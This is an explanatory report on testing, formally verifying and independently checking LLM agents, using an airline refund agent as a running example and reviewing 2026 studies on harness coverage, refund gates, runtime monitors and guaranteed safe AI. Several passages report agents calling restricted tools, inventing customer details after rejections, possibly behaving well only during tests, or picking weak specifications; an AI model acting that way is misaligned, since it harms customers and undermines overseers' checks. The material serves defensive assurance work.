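In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured test coverage in ten widely used open-source agent systems, including the general-purpose agent OpenClaw and several coding agents. They looked most closely at code whose data or execution depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool call and runs the tool. On average, this code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches.

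| System | Model-dependent lines covered | Model-dependent branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code (highest) | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| RD-Agent (lowest line coverage) | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average of ten systems | 44% | 41% | 34% |

These figures would fall far short of what DO-178C requires even at Level C, where the tests have to reach every statement or the developer has to explain why not. The mutation scores are worse than the coverage figures because a test can execute a line without detecting a fault in it. About 38% of the inserted faults were in code that no test reached. Another 26% were in code that the tests executed, but the tests still passed.

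Of 700 decisions examined more closely in this code, the tests had exercised every outcome of 26%, some outcomes of another 25%, and none of the remaining half. Decisions about coordinating the agent's work and recovering from errors had especially poor coverage. Coverage was best for decisions that enforce a policy, as the airline's gate does, but the tests had tried every outcome for only 15 of those 30 decisions. A gate is poor support for lowering the model's assurance level if nobody has tested that it both allows and blocks actions correctly.

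Kimi Code's good results seem to come from reusable test components. Its developers have fake models that return properly formed replies, and local stand-ins for the servers the agent connects to. OpenClaw's tests also use fake replies, but its developers have to rebuild much of the setup for each situation.

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses an LLM to write tests for uncovered code. The main difficulty is that the parts of a harness exchange data in particular formats and rely on events happening in a particular order. A test that breaks these rules may crash before it reaches the code it targets, or report a bug that could never happen in use. HarnessTester therefore instructs the LLM to follow the rules and lets it look up the relevant definitions in the code.

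In two hours per system, it raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points. It then found 122 bugs in the latest releases of the systems. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those by the time of the study. One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The harness masked passwords and other secrets before saving a record of the agent's actions, but it missed secrets in nested lists. Conversations with the agent might never reveal this fault, because the agent can do its job correctly while the harness writes a customer's password to a file.

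### Covering the connections between agents and tools

Code coverage doesn't show whether the tests have exercised the ways an agent can use its tools. The same few lines of code may execute every tool call, so a test that only changes a seat could cover the lines that also issue refunds. Testing is more complicated in systems with several agents, because one agent can hand a conversation to another.

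Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, address this by drawing the system as a graph. Its points are agents and tools, and its lines show which agents may use which tools and which may hand work to each other. Four criteria follow from the graph:

- Agent coverage requires a test to reach every agent that a conversation can get to.
- Allowed-tool coverage requires every agent to use each tool it is allowed to use.
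- Restricted-tool coverage requires evidence of what happens when an agent is tempted to use a tool it isn't allowed to use.
- Delegation coverage requires every possible handoff to happen.

One of the ten workflows is an airline service desk that OpenAI publishes as a programming example. A triage agent passes customers to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seats, and both can pass them back. Each of these two agents has one tool. The workflow therefore has three agents, two allowed uses of a tool, four restricted uses and four handoffs, for a total of 13 obligations to cover in testing. The ten workflows together have 403.

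For each obligation, an LLM wrote a customer message that should trigger the behaviour without naming the agent or tool. The system ran the message and, if the expected event didn't occur, gave the LLM the result so it could try again, up to five attempts in total. A program checked the recorded events, so a message that merely sounded suitable didn't count as a success.

| Behaviour | Triggered | Share |
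|---|---|---|
| An agent uses an allowed tool | 45 of 65 | 69% |
| An agent hands work to another | 31 of 41 | 76% |
| An agent tries to use a restricted tool | 23 of 248 | 9% |

The figures here come from the paper's tables, whose totals add up to 403 obligations. The abstract instead gives 54 of 75 for allowed tools and 36 of 48 for handoffs, which would bring the total to 420.

Most of the failures to trigger an allowed behaviour involved agents that were several handoffs away or had overlapping jobs. In one workflow, the extraction had also listed some handoffs as tools, and the test system couldn't call them as ordinary functions. An uncovered connection can therefore result from a weak test or a mistake in the graph, as well as from a fault in the agent.

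When a test triggers a call to a restricted tool, that is a bad result. Some agents could be persuaded to skip a specialist and use its tool themselves. But in these workflows a tool was restricted for an agent simply because the developer hadn't connected the two, and the test system used stand-ins that recorded and refused each forbidden call. The 23 calls therefore show what the model will try to do, and a gate could still block them.

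### What it means to cover a path once

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once, and a single run of an agent shows only that a path is possible. In one of their examples, an agent was supposed to hand Spanish speakers to a colleague who speaks Spanish. It answered the first three test messages itself and made the handoff only on the fourth, which explicitly allowed for connecting the customer to someone else. The handoff counted as covered even though most of the messages had failed to produce it.

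A handoff that works only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of happening at least once in five independent attempts, and a coverage report would then list it the same way as a handoff that always works. For restricted tools, the error goes in the opposite direction. If an agent tries a forbidden call in one attempt out of ten, five attempts will miss it 59% of the time. The 225 restricted calls that no attempt triggered are therefore weak evidence that the model follows those restrictions.

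*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that no standard for how much testing an agent needs is widely accepted, and that any such standard has to account for this variation between runs. A simple improvement is to repeat each test that covers a path and report how often the agent followed that path. For refunds above 500 dollars, the airline already knows that the agent handed over to a person in 19 of 20 runs, which is more informative than a tick in a coverage table.

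Covering a path doesn't show that the agent handled it correctly. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made tools in the airline workflow return garbled data, the agent sometimes invented a plausible answer from it. The run still passed their robustness check, which required only that the agent try the tool, not crash, and give a substantial reply without exposing the raw error message.

### Looking for gaps in safety benchmarks

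An airline may also rely on a published benchmark to test whether its agent uses tools safely. There is no list of all the dangerous situations such a benchmark should contain, so nobody can calculate what percentage it covers. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeAudit, an indirect way to look for gaps.

The researchers first used an LLM to turn the benchmark's unsafe cases into short rules, such as confirming a recipient before sending money. They selected a small set of these rules that prevented the unsafe behaviour in those cases and added them to the agent's prompt. Another LLM then worked through possible sequences of tool calls and wrote 500 new test cases for the same tools. If the agent still behaved unsafely in a new case despite the rules, the researchers counted that case as uncovered by the benchmark.

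In one new case, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link from that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded one. Each tool call looks reasonable by itself, so a benchmark that checks calls separately could easily miss the mistake.

Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, such as email and travel, the average share of uncovered cases was 45% for agents based on GPT-4o mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% for the stronger GPT-5, which was tested in five environments of one benchmark.

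The large differences between models show that this measure depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. A case can count as uncovered because the benchmark contains nothing like it or because the agent ignored a rule that applied. The LLM that judged safety also made errors. Chen and colleagues give its accuracy as 91.5%, so wrong verdicts could account for much of GPT-5's result. The audit is more convincing as a way to find missing tests than as an estimate of how many are missing.

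### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

HarnessTester provides the best evidence that coverage helps. Xiong and colleagues collected 250 past bugs that the systems' own tests had missed, and told each test generator which functions contained them. HarnessTester exposed 43 of the bugs. A version without its special support for realistic data exposed 15, and the best general-purpose tools exposed two. HarnessTester had also increased coverage the most, about twice as much as the simpler version had.

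Coverage and fault detection thus rose together, but they probably had a common cause. Tests with realistic data get further into the code and are more likely to produce a result that someone can recognise as wrong. HarnessTester still missed 83% of the past bugs even though it had their locations, so reaching faulty code is often not enough to reveal the bug.

Comparing the systems doesn't reveal a clear pattern either. HarnessTester examined 100 functions in most of them. It found five bugs in Kimi Code, where the existing tests covered 93% of the model-dependent lines. But it found only seven in GPT Researcher, with 11% coverage, and 15 in OpenClaw, with 57%. The systems differ in many other ways, and the releases in the bug search were sometimes newer than those in the coverage study, so the comparison is inconclusive. None of these studies ran a better experiment, which would compare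 test suites of the same size but different coverage on the same agent.

Looking for uncovered code has therefore been a good way to find faults in harnesses, but nobody has shown that a harness with 90% coverage has fewer remaining faults than one with 60%. For the model, there isn't even good evidence that looking for coverage gaps helps find faults. The airline should treat its coverage report mainly as a list of things to investigate, and use the mutation score to check whether its tests would detect a fault.

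### A coverage report for the airline

Suppose the airline's harness has 300 lines that depend on the model's output. Together, the 220 runs from the trace table and the direct tests of the gate execute 216 of them, or 72%. The other 84 lines fall into four groups.

| Code that never ran | Lines | Why the tests missed it | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of malformed tool calls | 41 | The model always wrote valid calls | Tests it with fixed replies that contain errors |
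| Limit on the number of steps | 22 | No conversation was long enough | Tests it with fixed replies that keep looking up a booking |
| Retry when the payment service doesn't answer | 15 | The simulated service always answered | Makes the simulated service time out |
| Automatic refunds for gold members | 6 | No requirement mentions them | Removes the code |

The retry turns out to be faulty. If the payment service doesn't answer within ten seconds, the harness sends the refund again without checking whether the first payment went through. The gate has already approved the refund, so it doesn't stop the second payment.

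At the volumes assumed for the test campaign, the airline pays about 300 refunds a day. If the service pays but answers too late in 1% of cases, three customers a day receive their money twice. At 310 dollars each, that costs the airline 930 dollars a day. Running more conversations with the same simulated service would never have revealed the fault.

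## Proving properties of the agent and of the code around it

A tester found the airline's faulty retry by making the payment service respond late. Other faults may depend on combinations of events that no tester thinks of. A formal proof can rule out such faults because it covers every possible input.

### What a formal proof delivers

To prove that a program has a property, engineers state the property in formal logic and list what they assume about the program's surroundings. They then show, in steps that a computer can check, that the property follows from the code and those assumptions. The proof guarantees the property for every input, but only when the assumptions are true.

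The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and the processor. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of low-level code were correct. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled program.

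CompCert, a C compiler with a formally proved core, gives a rough idea of what such effort achieves. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to many C compilers and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and the few errors they found in it were all in parts that the proof didn't cover.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, explains how a developer can use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and the developer must justify every assumption. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for software on the A380.

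DO-333 still requires some tests on the aircraft's processor, because engineers usually prove things about source code rather than the compiled program that runs there. A proof also produces no structural coverage, because it doesn't execute the code. Developers instead have to show that the requirements are complete, that the proofs fully cover each one, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or dead code.

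### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

Researchers have built tools that prove properties of trained neural networks, and an annual competition called VNN-COMP compares them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a bounded region of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. The tool has to prove that every input in the region leads to a permitted output, or find an input that doesn't.

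Most of the leading tools calculate the range of values each neuron can output. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − y), where x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The tool repeats this through the network until it has a range for the final output. If every value in that range is permitted, the property is proved.

Simple ranges can be too wide because they ignore how quantities are related. For example, x − x is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the range of x, from 0 to 1, computes a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer. Better tools track some of the relationships, and when a range is still too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron that could be either active or inactive.

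In 2026 the best tool in the competition solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Tools have become much better at checking small networks. For ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each.

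The 94% depends heavily on which problems the competition includes. The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks, and almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, a benchmark with very small networks.

| Network | Parameters | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around some paraphrases gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of positions and speeds |
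| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slightly changing an image doesn't change its label |
| VGG16, the largest network | 138 million | The same, with changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

Qwen3-235B, the model from the repeatability experiment, has 235 billion parameters. That is about 1,700 times as many as VGG16 and 3 million times as many as the larger vision transformer, whose design is closer to a language model's. The VGG16 benchmark dates from 2022, and the 2026 competition included no larger network.

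The safeNLP problems come closest to the airline's situation because they involve text. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to label the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and the numbers for a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Rounding, which also causes problems on shared servers, can undermine the proofs. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results, so an output very close to the limit can end up on the wrong side. Verifiers also contain bugs. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

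Some researchers have applied these methods to small language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to bound how far the simplified networks used to interpret a model's layers could differ from the original layers. They checked one layer at a time because the verifiers don't yet scale to a full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries a related approach on BERT-tiny, a model with about 4 million parameters, using sets of five paraphrased sentences.

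Even with a fast enough verifier, many useful properties couldn't be proved because they would turn out to be false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2, a model from 2019, changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases, though some of those changes may be harmless.

### Why the refund rule doesn't fit this format

A property for one step of the airline's model might require that, for every input in a small region around one customer message, the next token doesn't begin a refund call. A proof would cover that message and its close variants at that step, but it wouldn't establish that the agent never issues an improper refund.

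The claim covers every conversation a customer could have, in any language and of any length, and no bounded region of numbers describes that set. It also covers a whole run, in which the model's output triggers a lookup and the result goes into the next prompt. A proof would therefore have to cover the harness, the booking system and many passes through the network.

Another problem is that whether a refund call is proper depends on the booking record and the identity check, which are outside the network. A call to refund 310 dollars may contain the same text for a customer who is owed the money and one who isn't.

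For the model alone, the claim is probably also false. Sampling gives almost every token some chance of coming next, so there is a tiny chance of a refund call in any conversation. Always choosing the most likely token would remove this objection, but not the others.

A weaker goal is to prove that the probability of a violation is below some limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to do this, and points out that earlier certification of transformers dealt mostly with deliberate changes to the input rather than rare failures. Such a bound could supplement the airline's test campaign, but it would still depend on which conversations customers have.

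### Proving the refund gate

The gate is a much easier target because it is short and every payment depends on it. As before, A means that the customer has proved their identity, B that the fare is refundable, and C that the airline cancelled the flight. After the corrections from earlier tests, the gate works like this:

1. If A is false, refuse.
2. Read the booking record. If B and C are both false, refuse.
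3. Calculate the amount owed from the record. If it is above 500 dollars, send the request to a person.
4. If the booking is already marked as refunded, refuse.
5. Mark the booking as refunded and pay the amount owed.

The gate locks the booking record while it handles a request, so two requests for the same booking can't overlap.

The airline wants to prove an invariant, a statement that stays true no matter what happens. Here the invariant is that every payment so far satisfied A AND (B OR C), was for the amount owed, was at most 500 dollars, and was the only payment for its booking.

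Before the first request there are no payments, so the invariant is true. Suppose it is true after some number of requests and another one arrives.

- If A is false, the gate stops at step 1 and pays nothing. This covers four of the eight combinations of conditions.
- If A is true but B and C are both false, the gate stops at step 2 and pays nothing. This covers one combination.
- In the other three combinations, the refund rule permits a payment. If the amount is above 500 dollars or the booking is already marked, the gate stops at step 3 or 4. Otherwise, it pays the amount owed. The gate marks every booking before paying, so an unmarked booking has had no earlier payment.

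The invariant is still true in each case, so it remains true after any number of requests.

This proof adds little for the three conditions alone, since the airline has already tested all eight combinations, and four could have been enough for MC/DC. But the proof also covers every amount and every sequence of requests, which no test campaign could try in full. It doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so it holds even if the model misunderstands every customer or the vendor replaces the model.

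Like the airline's original policy, the invariant forbids wrong refunds but doesn't require correct ones. The airline could also prove that the gate pays whenever it receives a valid request within the limit, but it would still need to test whether the model makes the request.

### What the proof assumes

The proof moves the remaining risk into its assumptions, and the airline has to check those in other ways.

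| Assumption | How it could fail | What the airline can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through the gate | The seat tool pays back money when a customer moves to a cheaper seat | Let only the gate send money |
| The booking data are true | An employee marks the wrong flight as cancelled | Compare refunds with flight records every day |
| The identity check is true | Someone else has the customer's phone | Ask for further proof before larger refunds |
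| The payment service pays once per refund | It treats a retry as a new refund | Give each refund a number and test the service with repeated requests |
| The formula matches the policy | Somebody translated the policy wrongly | Have the policy's owner check the results |

The first assumption may be the easiest to break by accident. A programmer who later adds a tool may not know about the proof, and adding the tool won't change the gate's code.

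False data can also cost money even when the gate works exactly as proved. The airline pays about 300 refunds a day. If one in 1,000 of them depends on an incorrect booking record, the airline makes about 110 wrong payments a year, worth about $34,000 at $310 each.

### Translating rules into logic

Before anyone can prove that code follows a policy, somebody has to translate the policy into logic. LLMs can do this quickly, but a formula can be valid logic and still have the wrong meaning.

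*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and graded the certainty of nine main findings using GRADE, a method from medicine. It graded two findings Moderate and seven Very Low. A Very Low grade means the true figure is likely to be substantially different from the reported one.

Over 90% of LLM translations into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, are syntactically correct, a finding graded Moderate. Evidence on whether the translations have the right meaning is graded Very Low because it comes from one benchmark in a narrow area. On that benchmark, which uses planning problems, GPT-4o wrote 96.1% of its translations in valid notation, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current models may well do far better on a company policy such as a refund rule, since GPT-4o is an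 old model and the benchmark doesn't cover company policies.

A formula can be valid notation and still have the wrong meaning, which matters however rarely it happens. Suppose an LLM leaves out the brackets in the refund rule, and the resulting formula lets unverified customers claim refunds for cancelled flights. A programmer could write a gate that follows this formula, and a proof checker would correctly confirm that the gate follows it.

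The airline can check the translation of a short rule by listing its consequences. The owner of the refund policy may not read logic, but they can look at all eight combinations and say which should lead to a payment. The wrong formula permits payment in five of them instead of three. For a longer policy, a computer can generate examples in which two candidate translations disagree. These checks cover only the translation. If the policy itself is ambiguous, as with the return ticket, its owner has to decide what it means.

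### How gates affect real agents

An agent that is blocked from taking a wrong action still has to finish the customer's task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested whether it can on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any properly formed request even if the policy forbids it. They wrote four gates that read the booking database before a change and reject changes that break a particular rule. GPT-4o mini ran every task five times with the gates and five times without them.

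With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with 15 runs per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. The gates rejected 132 calls, with at least one rejection in a third of the runs. They needed no extra model calls, so they added almost no overhead. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate rejected a call, as one would expect if the gates caused it.

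Gates helped because 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. The agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong while it can still try another approach. Some of the gain may therefore come from the explanation given with each rejection, but the study didn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the rejection itself.

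Reddy and colleagues compared each call the gates blocked with the task's correct solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Both gates are deterministic, and a proof could show that each follows its code, but the baggage gate's code was apparently a poor translation of the policy.

These gates also fail open, so if one crashes, the harness carries out the call anyway. Failing open avoids blocking valid requests, but it would invalidate the airline's proof. The airline's gate has to refuse the call when it can't reach a decision, as its requirement for an unresponsive database already specifies.

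With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, and the gates rejected calls in 43 of 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 percentage points. They also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. In a separate test on retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, the gates brought no improvement.

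### Checking a plan before it runs

A gate checks one request at a time, so it may block a step after the agent has already made an irreversible change. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent first write a plan, a small program that lists the tool calls, their order and the conditions for each.

Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, then checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan does not get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. For example, an agent might plan to look up a booking, check that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. The policy also requires the agent to check that none of the flights has departed, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns the reason. The agent can then correct the plan before calling any tools.

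A monitor checks each call against the same rules while the agent works, because the agent may depart from its plan or the verifier may not have completed its check. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way to proceed.

The table gives the results on the τ²-bench airline tasks. The first figure in each cell is for the agent with the policy only in its prompt, and the second is for the same model with Soteria.

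| Model | Tasks completed without a violation | Violations in 50 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34% → 60% | 29 → 0 | $0.03 → $0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% → 62% | 25 → 0 | $0.02 → $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 28 → 0 | $0.08 → $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% → 88% | 11 → 0 | $0.32 → $0.80 |

Two other rule-based monitors left between 5 and 24 violations on the same tasks, depending on the model.

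The zeros are counts of how often the agents violated the 24 formulas into which He and colleagues had translated the policy. The monitor blocks any call that would violate a formula, so the count must be zero if the monitor works. The agents could still have broken the written policy if the translation was wrong or incomplete, and the researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

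The refund formula requires only that the refund amount depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same booking. An agent that looks up the right booking and then calculates the wrong amount still satisfies it. The airline's gate is stricter because it calculates the amount itself.

When the researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time for two of the models, checking the plans removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. Plans seem to help mostly with finishing the task. He et al. didn't test their monitor without a plan, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit the airline could get from gates alone.

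The extra cost comes mainly from writing a new plan after each customer message. If the airline's costs rose as much as those for Claude Opus 4.6, it would pay an extra $4,800 a day for 10,000 conversations. That is hard to justify for refunds, where a few lines of code already enforce the rule, but the expense might make sense for longer procedures with many dependent steps. On a third benchmark, which gives the agent all its instructions at once, Soteria made tasks cheaper for most models, though two of the four also completed fewer tasks.

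Blocking doesn't always work well. Dantas and colleagues discuss an experiment on τ-bench in which a safety system intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. After a rejection, they often invented customer details and tried again. The experiment used two fairly small models, and this finding is also graded Very Low. The better results with plans and informative rejections suggest that success depends heavily on what the agent can do after a rejection. At the airline, a sensible default after two rejections is to transfer the customer to a person.

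### Checking recorded runs against formal rules

A monitor can check a rule only if the record contains the relevant facts. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined this using recorded runs from existing security benchmarks instead of running agents themselves. They checked the recordings with MonPoly, a program that evaluates rules about the order and timing of events. Their five general rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting data or sending money.

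On one benchmark, the rules flagged 70% of the runs in which an agent did something harmful, but also 29% of the harmless runs. At that rate, the airline would have to review about 2,900 harmless conversations every day. The rules didn't block anything, so the study didn't measure task success or cost.

The false alarms came from missing data in the recordings, not from the logic. The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule that required one flagged every risky action. They also had no real timestamps, so nobody could check a rule such as "within 24 hours". A more specific rule, which allowed payments to anyone who appeared in earlier account records, cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection fell from 79% to 70%.

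Approvals are easier to find in customer service. Kekatos and colleagues found that the customer had explicitly agreed before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs. But the agreement was somewhere in the conversation, so a program has to guess which words count as approval. They propose recording twelve facts about every event, including the time, the approval it relied on, and the state before and after it. The airline's harness has all of these facts when it calls a tool, so recording them takes little extra work.

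### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this approach far beyond refunds, by having developers of powerful AI systems provide a proof of safety. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm will never happen.

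Advocates of formal proof mainly argue that tests can't provide enough assurance when a single failure could be disastrous. Testers can't observe a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and a capable system might behave well only during tests. A proof wouldn't depend on which situations the testers chose.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two parts. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model of it. Proving that an AI system will never help cause a disease outbreak, for example, would require an accurate model of biology and human behaviour, and detailed data about the current state of the world. It would also require a definition of harm precise enough for a computer to check.

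Supporters can answer that engineers have always relied on approximate models with safety margins, and that a world model can include uncertainty. This approach works for bridges because engineers can still build useful ones with a cautious model. It is less clear that a cautious model of society would allow an AI system to do anything useful. If the model has to include every way a piece of advice might lead to harm, the verifier will reject almost all advice.

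For narrow tasks with well-defined data, the world model, specification and verifier already exist, but nobody has anything comparable for the agent's replies. In Soteria, the tool descriptions serve as the world model, the 24 formulas are the specification, and Dafny is the verifier. The airline's gate is a smaller example. Its world consists of a few database fields, which staff can check for errors.

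### What cheap proofs change

seL4 took 20 person-years, and that much effort used to be one of the strongest practical objections to formal proof. AI models now do much of this work. Dantas and colleagues cite a system that completed 86% of the proofs on a Dafny benchmark, again with a grade of Very Low. With Soteria, GPT-5.4 mini produced a plan that passed verification in 65 of 68 planning attempts, with up to eight retries each.

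Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate program checks every step and rejects any wrong one, however convincing it looks. Writing proofs is therefore one of the few tasks a company can give an unreliable model without weakening the result.

AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second at VNN-COMP 2026, solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. But it competed on the same small networks as the other tools, and verifying an LLM is still far beyond what these tools can do.

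Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps with the verifier in the guaranteed safe AI framework, but much less with the world model and the specification. An AI model can also draft a specification, but no proof checker can determine whether the draft matches what people wanted. There is also a new risk that a model producing both code and proof will choose a weak specification because it is easier to meet, such as one that a gate refusing every refund would satisfy. Someone should settle the specification before the model starts.

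The main benefit for the airline is that it can prove more of its ordinary code. At seL4's rate, a specialist would need about eight months to prove the 300 lines of its harness that depend on the model's output. With AI help this might take days, and the proof could cover the retry and the limit on steps as well as the gate. The airline would still need its sample of 7,900 conversations to find out how often the agent makes false promises.

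## Having someone independent do the checking

If a programmer misreads the airline's refund policy and then writes the gate, its tests and the specification for its proof, all three can match and still be wrong. Industries that certify software therefore have someone else check the work. How independent that person has to be depends on how much harm a failure could do.

### Three kinds of independence

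IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for verification and validation (IEEE, 2025), distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* explains what each means in practice. Reviewers are technically independent if they had no part in developing the software. They are managerially independent if they have a separate chain of command and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. They are financially independent if the developers don't control their budget.

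A reviewer can easily have one kind of independence without the others. Someone who never touched the code may still report to a manager who wants to release it on Friday, and a reviewer with a separate manager may run out of money after a week.

The reviewers also do more of the work themselves when more is at stake. Under the 2004 edition of the standard (IEEE, 2005), the verification team wrote and ran its own tests at the upper two of four integrity levels. At the lower two, it mostly checked the developer's tests and used their results.

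DO-178C also requires independence for more objectives at higher levels, from two at Level D to 30 at Level A. At Levels A and B, for example, someone other than the programmer has to check that the source code meets the low-level requirements, while at Level C the programmer can do it. This is mainly technical independence, because the second person can be a colleague with the same manager.

The US aviation authority, the FAA, adds a check from outside the company, but it can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. After the 737 MAX crashes, congressional investigators found that some Boeing employees in this role had felt undue pressure from the company.

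### How NASA checks its own missions

NASA set up an organisation for independent verification and validation (IV&V) in 1993, following recommendations from the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. More than 275 people work at its site in West Virginia, according to NASA's *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility*.

NASA requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for human spaceflight projects, projects costing more than a billion dollars, and some smaller ones. The reviewers usually start before there is any code. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) has them write their own plan and ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and whether it will respond as expected under bad conditions. At the airline, asking the first question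 would have exposed the missing duty to pay valid refunds.

The reviewers track each problem until someone resolves it. A colleague checks their most serious findings before the project team sees them, which reduces false alarms. The reviewers also attend the project's milestone reviews and judge whether the project is ready for the next stage.

Even this arrangement isn't completely independent. The reviewers negotiate their plan with the project, and the programme is administratively part of Goddard Space Flight Center, which builds spacecraft itself. If NASA's IV&V budget can't cover a project, the project has to either obtain a waiver or pay the reviewers itself, which weakens their financial independence. As a safeguard, NASA's head of safety and mission assurance weighs any request to reduce IV&V.

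NASA reports that new tools and perspectives revealed problems in the Shuttle and the space station well into their operation, even though its best engineers had worked on both. This is the independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme's own account of its value, and it doesn't compare similar missions with and without IV&V. Still, it suggests that skilled people can overlook the same problems for years.

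### Separate work and shared mistakes

An independent checker who gains nothing from a release has less reason to ignore a fault, and can also make different mistakes than the developer. Separate managers and budgets help with incentives, but they don't prevent two honest people from misreading the same sentence.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) provides the classic evidence, which Butler and Finelli used to argue against multiplying failure rates. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

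Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

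About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but can give wrong answers when the computer rounds. More than one student checked for only one of the two possible angles when working out whether three points lay on a line. In the preliminary analysis, shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a different location and teachers hadn't prevented them. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce such faults.

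The experiment used students and one small problem, and supporters of multi-version programming disputed it. Knight and Leveson also didn't conclude that a second version is useless. At least one program failed on about 16,500 of the million inputs, and in 92% of those cases only one did, so comparing its output with another program's would have revealed the failure. One unusually poor program was involved in more than half of those cases, but a second opinion can still be worth having.

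### Whether different models make different mistakes

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, because people can't read everything agents produce. The checking model has no career or financial stake in the result, but it may well make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

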